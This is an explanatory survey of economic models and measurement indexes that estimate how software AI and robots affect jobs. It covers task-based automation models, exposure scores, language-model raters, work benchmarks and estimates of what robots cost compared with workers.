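The demand elasticity, ε, measures how strongly buyers respond to price. At an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about 2 percent. If ε stays constant, the number of visits changes by a factor of 0.6^(−ε). Each visit takes 0.6 of the old hours, so

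employment = 0.6 × 0.6^(−ε) = 0.6^(1−ε), with the old level as 1.

Employment falls if ε is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The first two rows of the table apply the formula, and each of the other rows changes one assumption about costs.

| Assumptions | Elasticity | Price | Visits | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine costs nothing, price is all wages | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| Machine costs nothing, price is all wages | 2 | 0.60 | 2.78 | 1.67 |
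| Machine costs 90% of the wages it saves | 2 | 0.96 | 1.09 | 0.65 |
| Wages are only half the price | 2 | 0.80 | 1.56 | 0.94 |

The third row shows a so-so technology. Customers respond strongly to price, but the price hardly falls, and a third of the jobs are lost. The fourth row shows that even elastic demand may not preserve employment in a business with large costs other than wages.

The example leaves out several effects. A company that needs 67 percent more cleaners will probably have to pay more to recruit them, which raises the price and reduces the growth. Elasticity is unlikely to stay constant over a price cut of 40 percent, since an office that is already cleaned daily has little use for a second clean. A company with few competitors may keep the saving as profit. The example also leaves out new tasks and the work created elsewhere when customers spend the money they save.

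Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will do the other 10 percent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans asks when that remainder becomes a better job and when it becomes just a smaller one. The same number of people will stay fully employed only if customers buy ten times as much of the service or if it becomes worth spending ten times as long on the remaining tenth.

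### Jobs that need every task done well

The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 theory of production after the seal. In the theory, one bad step ruins the product, however good the others are. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation* (2026), apply the idea to the tasks within one job.

Their model multiplies the quality of the tasks together instead of adding it up. A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and the quality of each task equals a, the worker's productivity, times the hours spent on it. With the time split evenly, output is

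(a × h / n)^n.

If machines take over k of the tasks and do each at quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over the rest, and output becomes

θ^k × (a × h / (n − k))^(n−k).

A worker with ten hours, five tasks and a equal to 1 spends two hours on each task, does each at a quality of 2, and produces 2 to the fifth power, or 32. Once machines do two of the tasks, the worker can spend 3.3 hours on each of the other three, which raises their quality to 3.3. If the machines match the worker's old quality of 2, output rises to 148. If the machines' quality is only 0.93, less than half the worker's old quality, output stays at about 32 because the worker does the remaining tasks better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism, and it explains why automating part of a job can raise the worker's pay.

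These numbers are too high to use as a forecast. In the model, quality rises in proportion to time without limit, so a worker who doubled the hours spent on each of the five tasks would produce 32 times as much. In practice, an extra hour may be worth a lot when spent talking with a lonely client, but not when spent checking tyre pressure. Workers also have to be able to bargain for a share of the gain to benefit from it.

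The protection ends when machines can do a job's last remaining task. In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec (2021) derives that demand for people in the remaining steps rises while a task is partly automated and falls once the whole task is. Jobs with few tasks reach that point soonest. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, adds that firms also try harder to automate such jobs. If a worker has 20 tasks, spending $10 million to automate one gives the firm back some of the worker's time, but spending the same amount on the last remaining task saves the whole wage. The argument is strongest for a small employer, because a company with a hundred people in the job can automate a task that takes 5 percent of their time and employ 95.

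A job may also disappear suddenly. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task changes the return on automating the others, so firms may adopt no machines for a long time and then adopt several at once. Rising pay in a partly automated job is therefore poor evidence that the job is safe.

Employers can also split up the job. A hospital whose software reads scans might give one senior doctor all the consultations and hire a technician to monitor the software. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) shows that protecting the bundle of tasks in a senior job can eliminate a junior role that used to handle the automated task. The order of the work matters too. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring steps, so ten automatable steps in a row are more likely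 to be automated than ten scattered among steps that need a person.

The same reasoning applies to the whole economy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that large gains in growth will not come until machines do the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that hold back output, and that people will have scarce work to do until then. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that wages first rise with automation and then fall. If task complexity has a limit, full automation arrives in finite time and wages collapse. If it has no limit and enough hard tasks remain, wages can rise forever.

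Farboodi and colleagues are less hopeful, because machines in their model eventually learn the tasks the economy can't do without. The need for every task raises wages while machines' abilities stay fixed, but it holds wages down in the long run.

### The expert part and the easy part

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) models who else could do the work that machines leave, which the O-ring model leaves out. In its model, a worker must be able to do every task in a job that machines don't do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter. If machines do the easy tasks, fewer people qualify and pay rises. If machines do the hard tasks, more people can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls.

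Their main example compares two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018 their numbers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Stock and inventory clerks lost tracking and price calculations and kept counting and shelving. Over the same period their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

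To test the idea across 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson identified the tasks each occupation had lost and gained by comparing task descriptions in the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with those in the 2018 O*NET. The two sources word the same task differently, so Autor and Thompson used a language model to turn each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counted two tasks as the same if their numbers were close. They measured the expertise a task requires by the vocabulary in its description. A task scores high if its description uses words that are rare in general reading and belong to one field, such as "conduit".

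A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with an 18 percent rise in wages, and a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation with about 5 percent lower employment. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with occupations that gained 10 percent more tasks having 14 percent higher employment and about 3 percent higher wages. So losing tasks tends to reduce employment in an occupation, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's displacement effect implies, but losing its hardest tasks also opens it to more people.

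Changes in wages might have caused the changes in expertise, so the paper also examined what would have happened to each occupation if all its 1977 routine tasks had disappeared. Expertise and wages later fell in occupations where the routine tasks were the hard part of the job, and rose where they were the easy part. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of job postings in 39 countries that found a similar pattern after ChatGPT's launch, with slightly higher pay in jobs whose lower-skill tasks were exposed to AI.

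The pattern is real but weak, with changes in expertise accounting for about 4 percent of the variation in wage changes that the other variables leave unexplained. The vocabulary score also ranks some jobs oddly. For example, it places dental assistants well above computer scientists. When average pay fell, Autor and Thompson could not tell whether existing workers had taken pay cuts or less expert workers had joined and lowered the average.

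The model assumes a demand elasticity above 1, so a more productive occupation always sells enough extra output to keep its workers busy. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks may have become fewer because businesses needed only a limited amount of bookkeeping, rather than because few people qualified. The pay figures fit the expertise account better, since limited demand would not normally raise wages by 39 percent.

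Automation can also lower the skill an occupation requires at one time and raise it at another. In their 2026 essay, Autor and Thompson describe how scanners and inventory systems removed the skilled part of warehouse work and left the carrying and packing. If robots now take over the carrying and packing, there may be fewer warehouse jobs, but those that remain may be more technical and better paid.

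### A truck driver and a home care aide

Suppose a driverless system takes over the motorway part of long truck trips, which fills 80 percent of a driver's hours, and people still drive at each end. Freight would have to grow fivefold to keep every driver busy. Suppose also that drivers' pay makes up 40 percent of the price of a haul and the system costs nothing. The price would then fall by 32 percent, and even with a demand elasticity of 2, employment would drop to 43 percent of its old level. New tasks, such as supervising trucks from a control room, would bring back some hours, though not necessarily for the same people.

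Bottleneck models also suggest little protection for long-haul drivers. The Imas essay argues that because other people do most of the loading and logistics, a long-haul driver's job consists of very few tasks, which gives companies a strong reason to automate all of it. The focus mechanism hardly helps drivers either, because spending longer backing into a dock does not improve the delivery.

In the expertise model, the result depends on which part of the driving is automated. If the system drives on the motorway and leaves city streets and tight loading bays to people, the remaining work is harder, and there should be fewer drivers, earning more. If it drives from door to door and a person rides along to handle the freight and paperwork, the job no longer requires a truck licence, and the model predicts more workers at lower pay. The bottleneck models predict that the ride-along job disappears.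 They are more convincing here, because a haulage company would buy the system to avoid paying someone to be in the cab. The expertise model rules out that outcome by assuming that every occupation keeps some simple tasks that only people can do. Autor and Thompson concede that telephone operators, whose numbers collapsed, don't fit the model.

Suppose software takes over a home care aide's notes, rotas and medication reminders, which fill 15 percent of the hours, and wages again make up the whole price. Under the formula from the cleaning example, employment falls to 0.92 of its old level at an elasticity of 0.5 and rises to 1.18 at an elasticity of 2. Families who can't afford enough visits might well buy more when the price falls. But where a public agency fixes the number of visits, a lower cost may only shrink the budget.

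The O-ring model fits care work better than it fits trucking. Perfect notes don't make up for a client's fall in the bath, and the aide can spend the twenty minutes saved on safer washing or a longer conversation, so the aide's work should become more valuable. Under the expertise model, the same software could lower the aide's pay. Autor and Thompson score the expertise of health and nursing aides 0.65 standard deviations below that of the average occupation. If keeping medication records is the task that takes the most training, automating it opens the job to more applicants. The models conflict because the O-ring prediction is based on what the remaining work is worth to the client and the expertise prediction on how many people can do it, and pay depends on both.

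Software could also add to the aide's job. Autor and Thompson's essay suggests that diagnostic AI could let nurse practitioners take on work that only doctors do now, if licensing rules allow it, and aides might take on some of a nurse's work in the same way. That would add expert tasks, so both models would predict higher pay.

In the expertise model, only people can wash and lift clients, so the model would no longer apply to the aide's job if robots could do this work. The aide's only remaining task might be talking with clients. If clients insisted on a person for that, the job would survive, but almost anyone would qualify for it.

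## Ratings of which jobs software AI can do

Software can raise or lower a home care aide's pay, depending on which of the aide's tasks it can do. Economic models of the job take that list of tasks as given. Since 2013, researchers have tried to draw up such lists for every occupation by having people or computers rate the work, producing an exposure index that scores each occupation. The workers rated most at risk were low-paid in early indexes and are well-paid in recent ones. The technology changed in between, but researchers also changed how they build the scores.

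### How researchers build an index

Researchers first choose what to rate. Most rate the task statements in O*NET, while some rate the abilities, such as finger dexterity or written comprehension, that O*NET records for each occupation. They then score each task against a fixed question, using a panel of AI experts, crowd workers hired online, the text of patents or, since 2023, a language model. Finally, they average the scores within each occupation, usually giving important tasks more weight.

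Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (*GPTs are GPTs*, 2023) built the most cited index by asking whether a large language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality. They label a task E1 if the model could do this alone, E2 if it would need extra software built around it, and E0 if it could not do it even then. The table applies their rubric to an invented home care aide with only five tasks.

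| Task | Importance (1 to 5) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Help the client wash and dress | 5 | E0 |
| Cook a meal | 4 | E0 |
| Write up the visit | 4 | E1 |
| Remind the client about medicines and log the doses | 4 | E2 |
| Keep the client company | 3 | E0 |

The importance ratings add up to 20. The aide's exposure is 4 / 20, or 0.20, if only E1 tasks count. It is (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 20, or 0.30, if E2 tasks count half, and 0.40 if they count in full. Eloundou and colleagues publish these three versions as α, β and γ, and other researchers mostly cite β.

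The task weights don't reflect how long each task takes, so a score of 0.30 does not mean that software can do 30 percent of the aide's day. An aide may spend forty minutes on washing and five on the notes, yet washing has a weight of 5 and the notes a weight of 4. The question also fits some tasks badly. If an aide spends half as long keeping a client company, the client gets half as much company, so the rater has to guess what the question means. If the rater decides that a chatbot would be good enough company and marks the task E1, the aide's score rises from 0.30 to 0.45.

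### From low-paid to high-paid work

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of the University of Oxford, made the first famous estimate in *The Future of Employment* (2013), which put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of computerisation. They rated whole occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they marked 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to predict the mark from nine O*NET measures of dexterity, creativity and social skill. They used the model to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations and counted those above 70 percent as high risk. Low-paid occupations were rated most at risk.

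Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn replied in a 2016 paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They argued that people with the same job title do different things, and that many workers in "high-risk" occupations spend part of the day dealing with customers or colleagues. Using a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, they put about 9 percent of jobs at high risk. But *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence* (Duckworth, Graham and Osborne, 2019) points out that the OECD calculation still started from estimates for whole occupations. The gap between 47 and 9 percent therefore comes from applying much the same judgments to individual workers, not from a disagreement about what machines can do. Most workers do a mixture of tasks that are easy and hard to automate, so few jobs cross a 70 percent line.

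The first index for machine learning averages tasks in the same way. In *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) turned the 2017 criteria for learnable tasks into 23 statements and had crowd workers rate their agreement with each one for 2,069 work activities. On a five-point scale, task scores have a standard deviation of 0.31 and occupation scores only 0.11, so nearly every occupation is close to the mean of 3.47. They concluded that machine learning would lead firms to redesign many jobs and fully automate few. That may be right, but an index that averages dissimilar tasks would give nearly the same result for any technology.

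Massage therapists scored lowest, at 2.78. Concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.90, just ahead of undertakers. The high scores for concierges and undertakers are hard to believe, because their work consists largely of dealing with people, and the crowd workers who gave the ratings are not experts on the subject. The scores had almost no correlation with pay (−0.14).

Duckworth and colleagues asked 156 researchers in machine learning and robotics whether existing technology could automate particular tasks, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (completely), and collected 4,599 ratings for tasks from 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to estimate ratings for all the other work activities in O*NET. Its estimates were within half a point of the experts' ratings 64.5 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent for always predicting the average. Office and sales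 jobs scored well above production, farming and transport jobs. The highest-paid and most educated occupations still tended to score lowest, though air traffic controllers, who earned about $125,000, were an exception at 2.93.

Well-paid workers began to look exposed once researchers asked specifically about AI. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans rated abilities instead of tasks. They asked crowd workers whether each of ten applications of AI, such as image recognition or language modelling, was related to each ability in O*NET, then weighted the answers by how much each occupation relies on that ability. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries scored near the top, and dancers at the bottom. The survey covered only whether an application and an ability were related, so a high score can mean that AI helps the worker, replaces the worker or just deals with similar material.

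In a 2020 paper, the economist Michael Webb used patents instead of raters' opinions to score tasks separately for robots, software and AI. He extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose disease", from patent titles and O*NET tasks, and scored each task by how often similar pairs appear in patents for a given technology. He found that robots and earlier software were aimed mainly at low-paid and middle-paid work, and AI at highly skilled work. The scores reflect what inventors wanted to protect rather than anyone's guess about the future, but they include inventions that never worked and miss those that firms keep secret.

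The ratings by Eloundou and colleagues completed the reversal. According to the AI company Cohere (2026), they found that 80 percent of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models, and 19 percent have at least half. Their scores correlate negatively with Frey and Osborne's after controlling for other measures, because language models can do little physical work. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a February brief, describes the same shift in exposure across the literature, from low-paid workers in repetitive jobs to analysts, administrators and managers.

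Some of this reversal is less informative than it looks. Rai's *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* compared three indexes with simple measures of how much thinking and how much manual work a job involves. Felten's scores and the GPT-4 version of Eloundou's largely reflect how cognitive the job is, while Webb's do not. The first two therefore add little for a reader who already knows that an actuary works at a desk and a roofer doesn't.

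The scores also become outdated, since they describe the language models of early 2023. They cover only American jobs and measure time saved on separate tasks whose output someone can check. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), Eloundou and colleagues stated these limits in their paper, but people who later used the scores have often left them out.

### Tasks that AI could practise

Ratings of what current models can do go out of date within months, so Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rate how easily a developer could train AI to do a task by reinforcement learning, which should stay accurate for longer. They had Google's language model Gemini 3.8 Flash score 17,951 pairs of an O*NET task and an occupation. The occupation matters because a legal secretary drafts letters from templates, while a chief executive's letters may involve strategy. They told the model to assume that training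 starts from a capable general model, to count methods that are plausible within five years, and to write its reasons before giving each score.

The first question is whether software can do most of the task or the task needs a body. The 43.9 percent of scored tasks that need a body receive zero. The model scores the other 10,045 from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, and the table gives their average scores.

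| Dimension | A high score means | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | a program can check the result | 5.2 |
| Simulability | developers can copy the setting cheaply in software | 5.6 |
| Observability | the needed information is in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | one case is much like the next | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | few decisions depend on earlier ones | 5.4 |
| Feedback | signals come quickly and for each step | 5.9 |
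| Tool access | software can do the work without clicking through screens | 6.6 |
| Tangibility | the task leaves a product that someone can grade | 6.6 |

If S is the average of a task's eight scores, its index is

RL = (S − 1) / 9 × 100.

A task whose ratings are all 1 has an index of 0, and one whose ratings are all 10 has an index of 100. If the hypothetical aide's visit notes average 7, their index is 66.7. Medicine reminders averaging 5.5 would get 50, and keeping the client company, averaging 3, would get 22.2. Washing and cooking get zero because they fail the gate. Weighted by importance as before, the aide scores 26.7, a little below the average occupation's 29.0.

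Data entry keyers score highest, at 76.1, followed by proofreaders at 75.5, payroll clerks at 75.2 and order clerks at 74.3. Travel agents, tax preparers and insurance claims clerks are also in the top ten. Much of this is clerical work that was already automatable under the routine-task hypothesis, so many of the jobs near the top of the index are what is left from an earlier wave of automation. Forty-seven occupations score exactly zero, including dishwashers, stonemasons and hotel housekeepers.

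Exposure on this index is highest among fairly well-paid workers. The average rises from 34.2 in the lowest tenth of earners to 42.7 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39.0 in the top tenth. Mid-level employees score higher than beginners or executives. The pay and seniority figures come from 94.5 million job records in online professional profiles. Housekeepers and farm workers rarely keep such profiles, so the true average for the lowest-paid is probably lower.

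Across all occupations, the index correlates at 0.912 with Eloundou's β. Among tasks that pass the gate, the correlation drops to 0.379, and to −0.102 with the human-rated version. The indexes match mainly because both rate physical work as something language models can't do, which fits Rai's criticism. Their ratings of desk work differ. Chief executives and musicians score high on Eloundou's index and low on this one, because their work is hard to simulate and people don't easily agree on whether it is good.

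The more useful disagreement is over jobs that score low with Eloundou and high here. Most are monitoring and control jobs, such as air traffic controllers, power plant and gas plant operators, railway conductors and supervisors of aircraft cargo handling. They involve little text, but instruments show the result of each decision immediately. Jobs in this group make up 3.3 percent of the job records and have an average salary of $75,798, compared with $93,783 for all records. The group also includes mental health counsellors and family therapists, which is surprising because Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink use psychotherapy as their example of a task whose results professionals dispute. These two occupations score only 5 to 7 points above the median, which is low because so many occupations consist of physical tasks that score zero.

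The formula's eight dimensions leave out the harm a mistake could do. An air traffic controller's work may be ideal for training AI and still be a poor candidate for automation if the system is wrong once in ten thousand decisions. Averaging the dimensions also lets high scores in some offset a fatal weakness in another. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink write that training is impractical when developers can't simulate the setting, but a task that scores 1 for simulability and 10 for everything else still gets 87.5 out of 100.

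The index covers only training in software, so its zero for housekeepers means the method does not apply to them. Researchers who rate what robots can do need a different scale.

### The government's categories

In 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) added a measure of AI exposure to its official job projections by combining five existing indexes. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (August 2026) cover 831 occupations. Three of the indexes are ratings of what AI could do: Felten's, Eloundou's, and one by the economist Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 Turbo apply Eloundou's rubric. The other two, from Anthropic and Microsoft, record which tasks people bring to those companies' chatbots.

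Because the raw scores have different scales, BLS converted each one into a percentile rank, the share of occupations that score below the occupation being ranked. It then took the median rank across the three ratings and the median across the two usage measures, and used a clustering algorithm to sort occupations with similar pairs of medians into four groups: low, moderate, high and very high. Some indexes don't cover every occupation, so BLS estimated 211 of the 4,155 ranks from the other data.

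Ranking occupations makes ratings on different scales comparable, but the ranks show only how occupations compare with each other. If language models improved enough to do twice as much of every job, no occupation would change its category. BLS acknowledges this, and adds that a category does not forecast employment or pay or distinguish automation from augmentation. Two of the three ratings also share a rubric, so the median will often follow Eloundou's approach even where Felten's disagrees. All three describe AI as of mid-2023 or earlier. The usage measures are newer, but they partly reflect who adopted chatbots early.

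### When the rater is a language model

A language model can rate every task in O*NET quickly and cheaply, and most of the recent indexes use one. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) tested how much the ratings depend on the choice of model by giving GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same tasks and Eloundou's rubric. The models agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of the labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model.

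This matters because economists use the scores to estimate AI's effect on employment. In Yin and colleagues' estimates, the effect on individual workers varied 2.4-fold depending on which AI model rated the jobs. The estimate for counties ranged from a statistically significant loss to a statistically insignificant gain. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes Yin and colleagues calling the whole design "circular" because the technology under study is used to measure its own reach. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin recommends publishing a range of estimates instead of a single number.

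Other comparisons of raters have been more reassuring, mostly because of what they compare. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), the share of British jobs with exposure above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent depending on the model, so the study uses only each job's rank. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated their scoring with two more models and found correlations of at least 0.964 between the rankings of occupations, though GLM-5.3, one of the added models, gave an average score of 33.1, compared with 29.0 from Gemini. For *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job advertisements, fourteen models rated the same jobs. On a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 for manual skill, 0.81 for exposure to language models and only 0.57 for how far AI complements people.

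So the raters agree much more on the order of occupations than on how exposed each one is. All of them rate data entry keyers as more exposed than dishwashers, for example. But the percentage of jobs counted as "highly exposed" depends heavily on who or what did the rating, so any such figure deserves little weight unless it comes with a range.

Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right, because developers train them on much of the same text. For medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' dictation, Eloundou's human raters put exposure at 0.23, while GPT-4 put it at 0.87. The only way to settle such a disagreement is to give AI the work and check the results.

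### Tests on real work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of language models' work on 6,648 O*NET tasks. They first used GPT-4 to pick out tasks where a language model might save at least 10 percent of the time. For each task they wrote up to two concrete assignments and had five of 41 language models complete each one. People with experience of the job then made more than 60,000 judgments of how a manager would see the answers, on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that the manager could use the answer without edits.

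Across all the models, 60 percent of the answers were usable without changes, 49.7 percent matched an average worker and 27 percent were better than that. The best available models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60 percent in spring 2024 to over 70 percent by autumn 2025. If that pace continued, success rates on most of these tasks would reach 88 to 97 percent by 2030. Mertens and colleagues regard this projection as an upper bound.

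Set beside the reinforcement-learning index, the results by type of job look upside down.

| Job family | Average RL index (0 to 100) | Answers usable without edits |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 56.1 | 55.6% |
| Office and administrative support | 53.2 | 63.9% |
| Business and financial | 50.4 | 55.6% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 11.7 | 69.0% |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 11.0 | 68.0% |
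| Construction | 7.6 | 68.4% |

Mechanics and builders have the lowest exposure in the first column and the highest success rates in the second, because Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink count physical tasks as zero and Mertens and colleagues leave them out. The test covers only the paperwork in a mechanic's job, which AI does well. The same is true of healthcare support, with a success rate of 68.0 percent, and building cleaning, at 66.8 percent. Neither column alone is a good measure of how much of a job AI can do, because the index mostly shows how much of the job is text and the success rate shows how well AI handles that text.

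AI did only slightly worse on long tasks than on short ones, with its success rate dropping by about 7 percentage points when the time a person needs rises tenfold. Mertens and colleagues therefore find no clear refuge for workers in long tasks. But each task had to be a written prompt containing all the information needed, with an answer of at most 700 words. The test therefore leaves out work that involves opening files, using software or talking with someone over several turns, which makes up most of a support call.

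If software succeeds 70 percent of the time, an employer also has to find the 30 percent of answers that are wrong. Somebody has to read each answer, and if reading it takes nearly as long as writing it, the firm saves very little.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder test, made up of 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly through the freelance marketplace Upwork. They include 3D models, animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use software and work through many steps on its own, received the client's brief and files. Human judges counted its work as a success only if a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's. The judges agreed with one another more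 than 94 percent of the time. The test excludes physical work and projects that require dealing with other people.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's model Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of the increase came from better test conditions. In the July tests each agent had a full desktop with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised its work until it was good enough or the budget ran out.

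These scores began far below those of Mertens and colleagues, although both tests used work from real occupations. This is partly because matching a paid professional is harder than meeting a manager's minimum standard. The projects also require finished files in many formats, and one bad element can spoil the whole, much as in the O-ring model. In both tests, though, the time a person needs for a task is a poor predictor of whether AI will succeed at it. The success rate on the freelance projects did not fall as the projects got longer. Agents took only a few minutes to finish some digital art that takes people hours, but they failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

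The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older models and then applied it to two newer ones. The AI judge put the models in nearly the right order but passed far more projects than people did. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 percent for people, and 18.8 percent of those by Anthropic's Opus 4.8, compared with 8.3 percent. Language models that rate exposure also rank well but are unreliable on the absolute level. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, while the 3D model that should have produced it was a crude, untextured shape. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and AI is still weak at operating that kind of software.

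A score on this index gives a rough test of whether using AI saves money. For Fable 5, the researchers capped spending at $150 a project. A client who tries the AI first, and hires a freelancer whenever it fails, saves money if the success rate times the freelancer's fee exceeds $150. At the average fee of $633, that requires a success rate above 24 percent, and Fable 5 reached only 15.8 percent. For the median project, at $200, the AI would have to succeed 75 percent of the time. This calculation leaves out the client's time for checking the work, which for a 3D model means opening the file in the right program and knowing what to look for.

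## Ratings of which jobs robots can do, and at what cost

Indexes of exposure to software reveal little about physical jobs such as cleaning hotel rooms. Physical tasks fill 46 percent of American working time, according to 최 (2026), *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean article about a study by Anthropic. That study, *What work can robots do?* (2026), by Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, rates which of these tasks existing robots can do and compares the robots' cost with a worker's. It finds that robots can do about three-quarters of physical work under the right conditions, but are cheaper than people for almost none of it.

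### What existing robots can do

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff define a robot as any autonomous physical machine that senses and acts, which includes driverless cars as well as production-line arms. They used Anthropic's language model Claude to rate roughly 19,000 tasks from about 900 occupations, then weighted the results by the time each task takes and the number of people in each job. This gives a share of working hours, which earlier indexes could not provide because they weighted tasks by importance.

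A physical task gets one of four ratings, depending on how much order a robot needs around it. The hotel examples are invented.

| A robot can do the task | Typical place | What this would mean in a hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | None | People do the work |
| Only in a space designed for robots | Assembly line | A fenced machine folds identical towels |
| In an orderly space that people also use | Warehouse | A cart takes linen along the staff corridor |
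| In a space that changes unpredictably | Street | A robot cleans a room whatever the guest has left in it |

Robots reach one of the last three levels for 74 percent of physical work, or 34 percent of all working time. But according to the investor Palihapitiya (2026), in *Physical AI*, they can do about two-thirds of that 34 percent only in spaces built for robots. That leaves about 11 percent of working time that robots could cover in warehouses, streets and everywhere else. The 74 percent therefore mostly measures what firms could automate if they rebuilt the workplace, an approach Autor called environmental control. This is more practical for a parcel company's sorting hall than for a hotel, which has little control over what guests leave on the floor.

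Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed to robots. Workers in exposed jobs are more often men, and they tend to have less education and lower pay. Nursing and general repair score low because robots can do little of that work, even in highly controlled places.

Adding the work that language models can do or speed up brings the exposed share of working time to about 80 percent. Anthropic describes the remaining fifth as highly interpersonal or dependent on physical skills that robots lack. Physical work beyond today's robots is about 12 percent of working time (26 percent of 46 percent), so at least 8 of the 20 unexposed percentage points must be non-physical work, presumably much of it interpersonal.

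These shares are estimates, not workplace measurements. 中村 (2026) notes in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, a Japanese account of the study, that Claude also estimated working times and costs, and that some ratings are based on examples of similar work. The problem Yin and colleagues found with language-model raters for software probably applies here too, so the order of occupations is more trustworthy than the exact 34 percent.

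### Cheaper than people for 0.3 percent of work

To compare costs, Legate-Yang and Massenkoff estimated what a firm would pay each year for a robot system that does as much work as one person, including purchase, installation, upkeep, power and human supervision. This is the cost rule from the hotel example. As Palihapitiya points out, a robot that works faster or needs less help is cheaper by this rule, even at the same price.

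Robots are cost-competitive for 0.3 percent of work, which is less than a hundredth of the work they can do. This is partly because the study starts from work that people still do. Car makers bought robots to fit windscreens long ago, for example, so few job descriptions now include that task. The 0.3 percent is the work that firms could still automate profitably at today's costs, and it is a poor measure of how much work robots have already taken over.

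The study also estimates that robots would be competitive for 0.8 percent of working time if they became 20 percent cheaper, and for 10 percent if they became about 70 percent cheaper. Robot prices have fallen by about 3 percent a year. At that rate, robots would cost about 30 percent of their original price after 40 years (0.97^40 ≈ 0.30), so Anthropic projects that robots will need 40 years to undercut people for a tenth of all work.

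In Anthropic's fastest scenario, rapid advances in robotics make costs fall up to four times faster, and robots reach 10 percent around 2040. A fall of 70 percent in 14 years is about 8 percent a year. The table applies both rates to work where the robot now costs 1.25, 3.3 and 5 times as much as the worker.

| Robot's cost today, worker = 1 | Fall needed | Work where robots would then be cheaper | Years at 3% a year | Years at 8% a year |
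|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 0.8% | 7 | 3 |
| 3.3 | 70% | 10% | 40 | 14 |
| 5 | 80% | above 10% | 53 | 19 |

According to the table, robots can do 34 percent of all work, but they would be cheaper than people for only 10 percent even if their cost fell by 70 percent. For the other 24 percent, they must now cost more than 3.3 times as much as people.

The calculation holds wages and the content of jobs fixed. If wages grew by 1 percent a year after inflation while robots became 3 percent cheaper each year, the 70 percent gap would close in about 30 years instead of 40. If displaced workers competed for the remaining tasks and pushed wages down, the gap would take longer to close.

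Researchers at MIT concluded in 2024 that only a minority of the visual tasks exposed to AI were worth automating at the costs of the time.

### Packing and welding

Packing is one of the few kinds of work where robots already compete on cost. According to 최, robots can do 97 percent of a packer's work, so a firm needs to keep a person for almost none of it. A packer also does similar things in one place all day, so one machine can stay busy.

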